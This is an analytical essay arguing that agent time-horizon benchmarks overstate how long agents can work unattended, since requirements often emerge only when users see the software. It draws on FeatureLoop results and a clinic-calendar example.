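People often judge how much work they can delegate to an agent by its time horizon. This is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes successfully in half of its attempts. Baumann and colleagues cite reports of a 12-hour horizon for coding, and newer models have since exceeded it. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for 12 hours and return with what the user wants.

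To measure a horizon, researchers need tasks with a fixed rule for success, so the agents are never tested on requirements that arrive late. Researchers also have to leave out tasks whose requirements nobody could write down in advance, such as "Build a calendar that the receptionists will like", even though clients most need estimates for this kind of task.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of building what the clinic's specification describes, and there is a 40% chance that the receptionists will want something different once they see it. If the two are independent, 30% of runs end with software the clinic keeps as it is (0.5 × 0.6). A longer horizon raises the 50% but does not lower the 40%, and may raise it, because a more capable agent can build more before anybody looks.

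FeatureLoop gives some idea of how much testing with a fixed specification can miss about the differences between models. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Flash each completed 39.3% of tasks when given all the requirements at the start. When they received requests in stages, along with corrections, Kimi completed 70.5% and Qwen 57.4%. That difference between them is only eight tasks out of 61, with one attempt at each, so luck may explain part of it. Scores on fixed tasks are still informative, since GPT-6 Astra came first under both conditions.

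### If agents guess what users want

The prediction that discoveries will accumulate at delivery has a serious weakness, because better models may work out needs that nobody stated. The clinic's rule about cancelled appointments is an easy case, since many booking systems presumably have such a rule and a model trained on enough software could well include it without being told. Anthropic's planner already expands short requests in this way.

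Agents seldom built ahead of requests in FeatureLoop. Its simulated user skips any request that the software already meets. Tasks had at most 2.4 later requests on average, and the user still had to make 2.27 of them, so agents had built ahead for no more than about 6% of later requests. Nobody had asked them to build ahead, and Feng and colleagues found that the earlier requests seldom contained enough information to do so safely.

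A model might get some of the missing information from other sources, such as the same user's earlier projects. It would have much more trouble anticipating double bookings before patients have started making them, or the length of an appointment before the doctors have agreed on it.

Wrong guesses also create extra work. Developers already have to correct agents that do more than they were asked. Anthropic instructed its planner to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features. A clinic that only wanted a calendar would have to maintain those features or have them removed.

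Researchers could give the same short requests to successive models and count the additions and removals users ask for in the first month of use. If both fell, agents would be inferring needs correctly, and long unattended runs would be less risky than the human record suggests. If additions fell while removals rose, users would still be discovering what they wanted at delivery, by finding features they didn't want.
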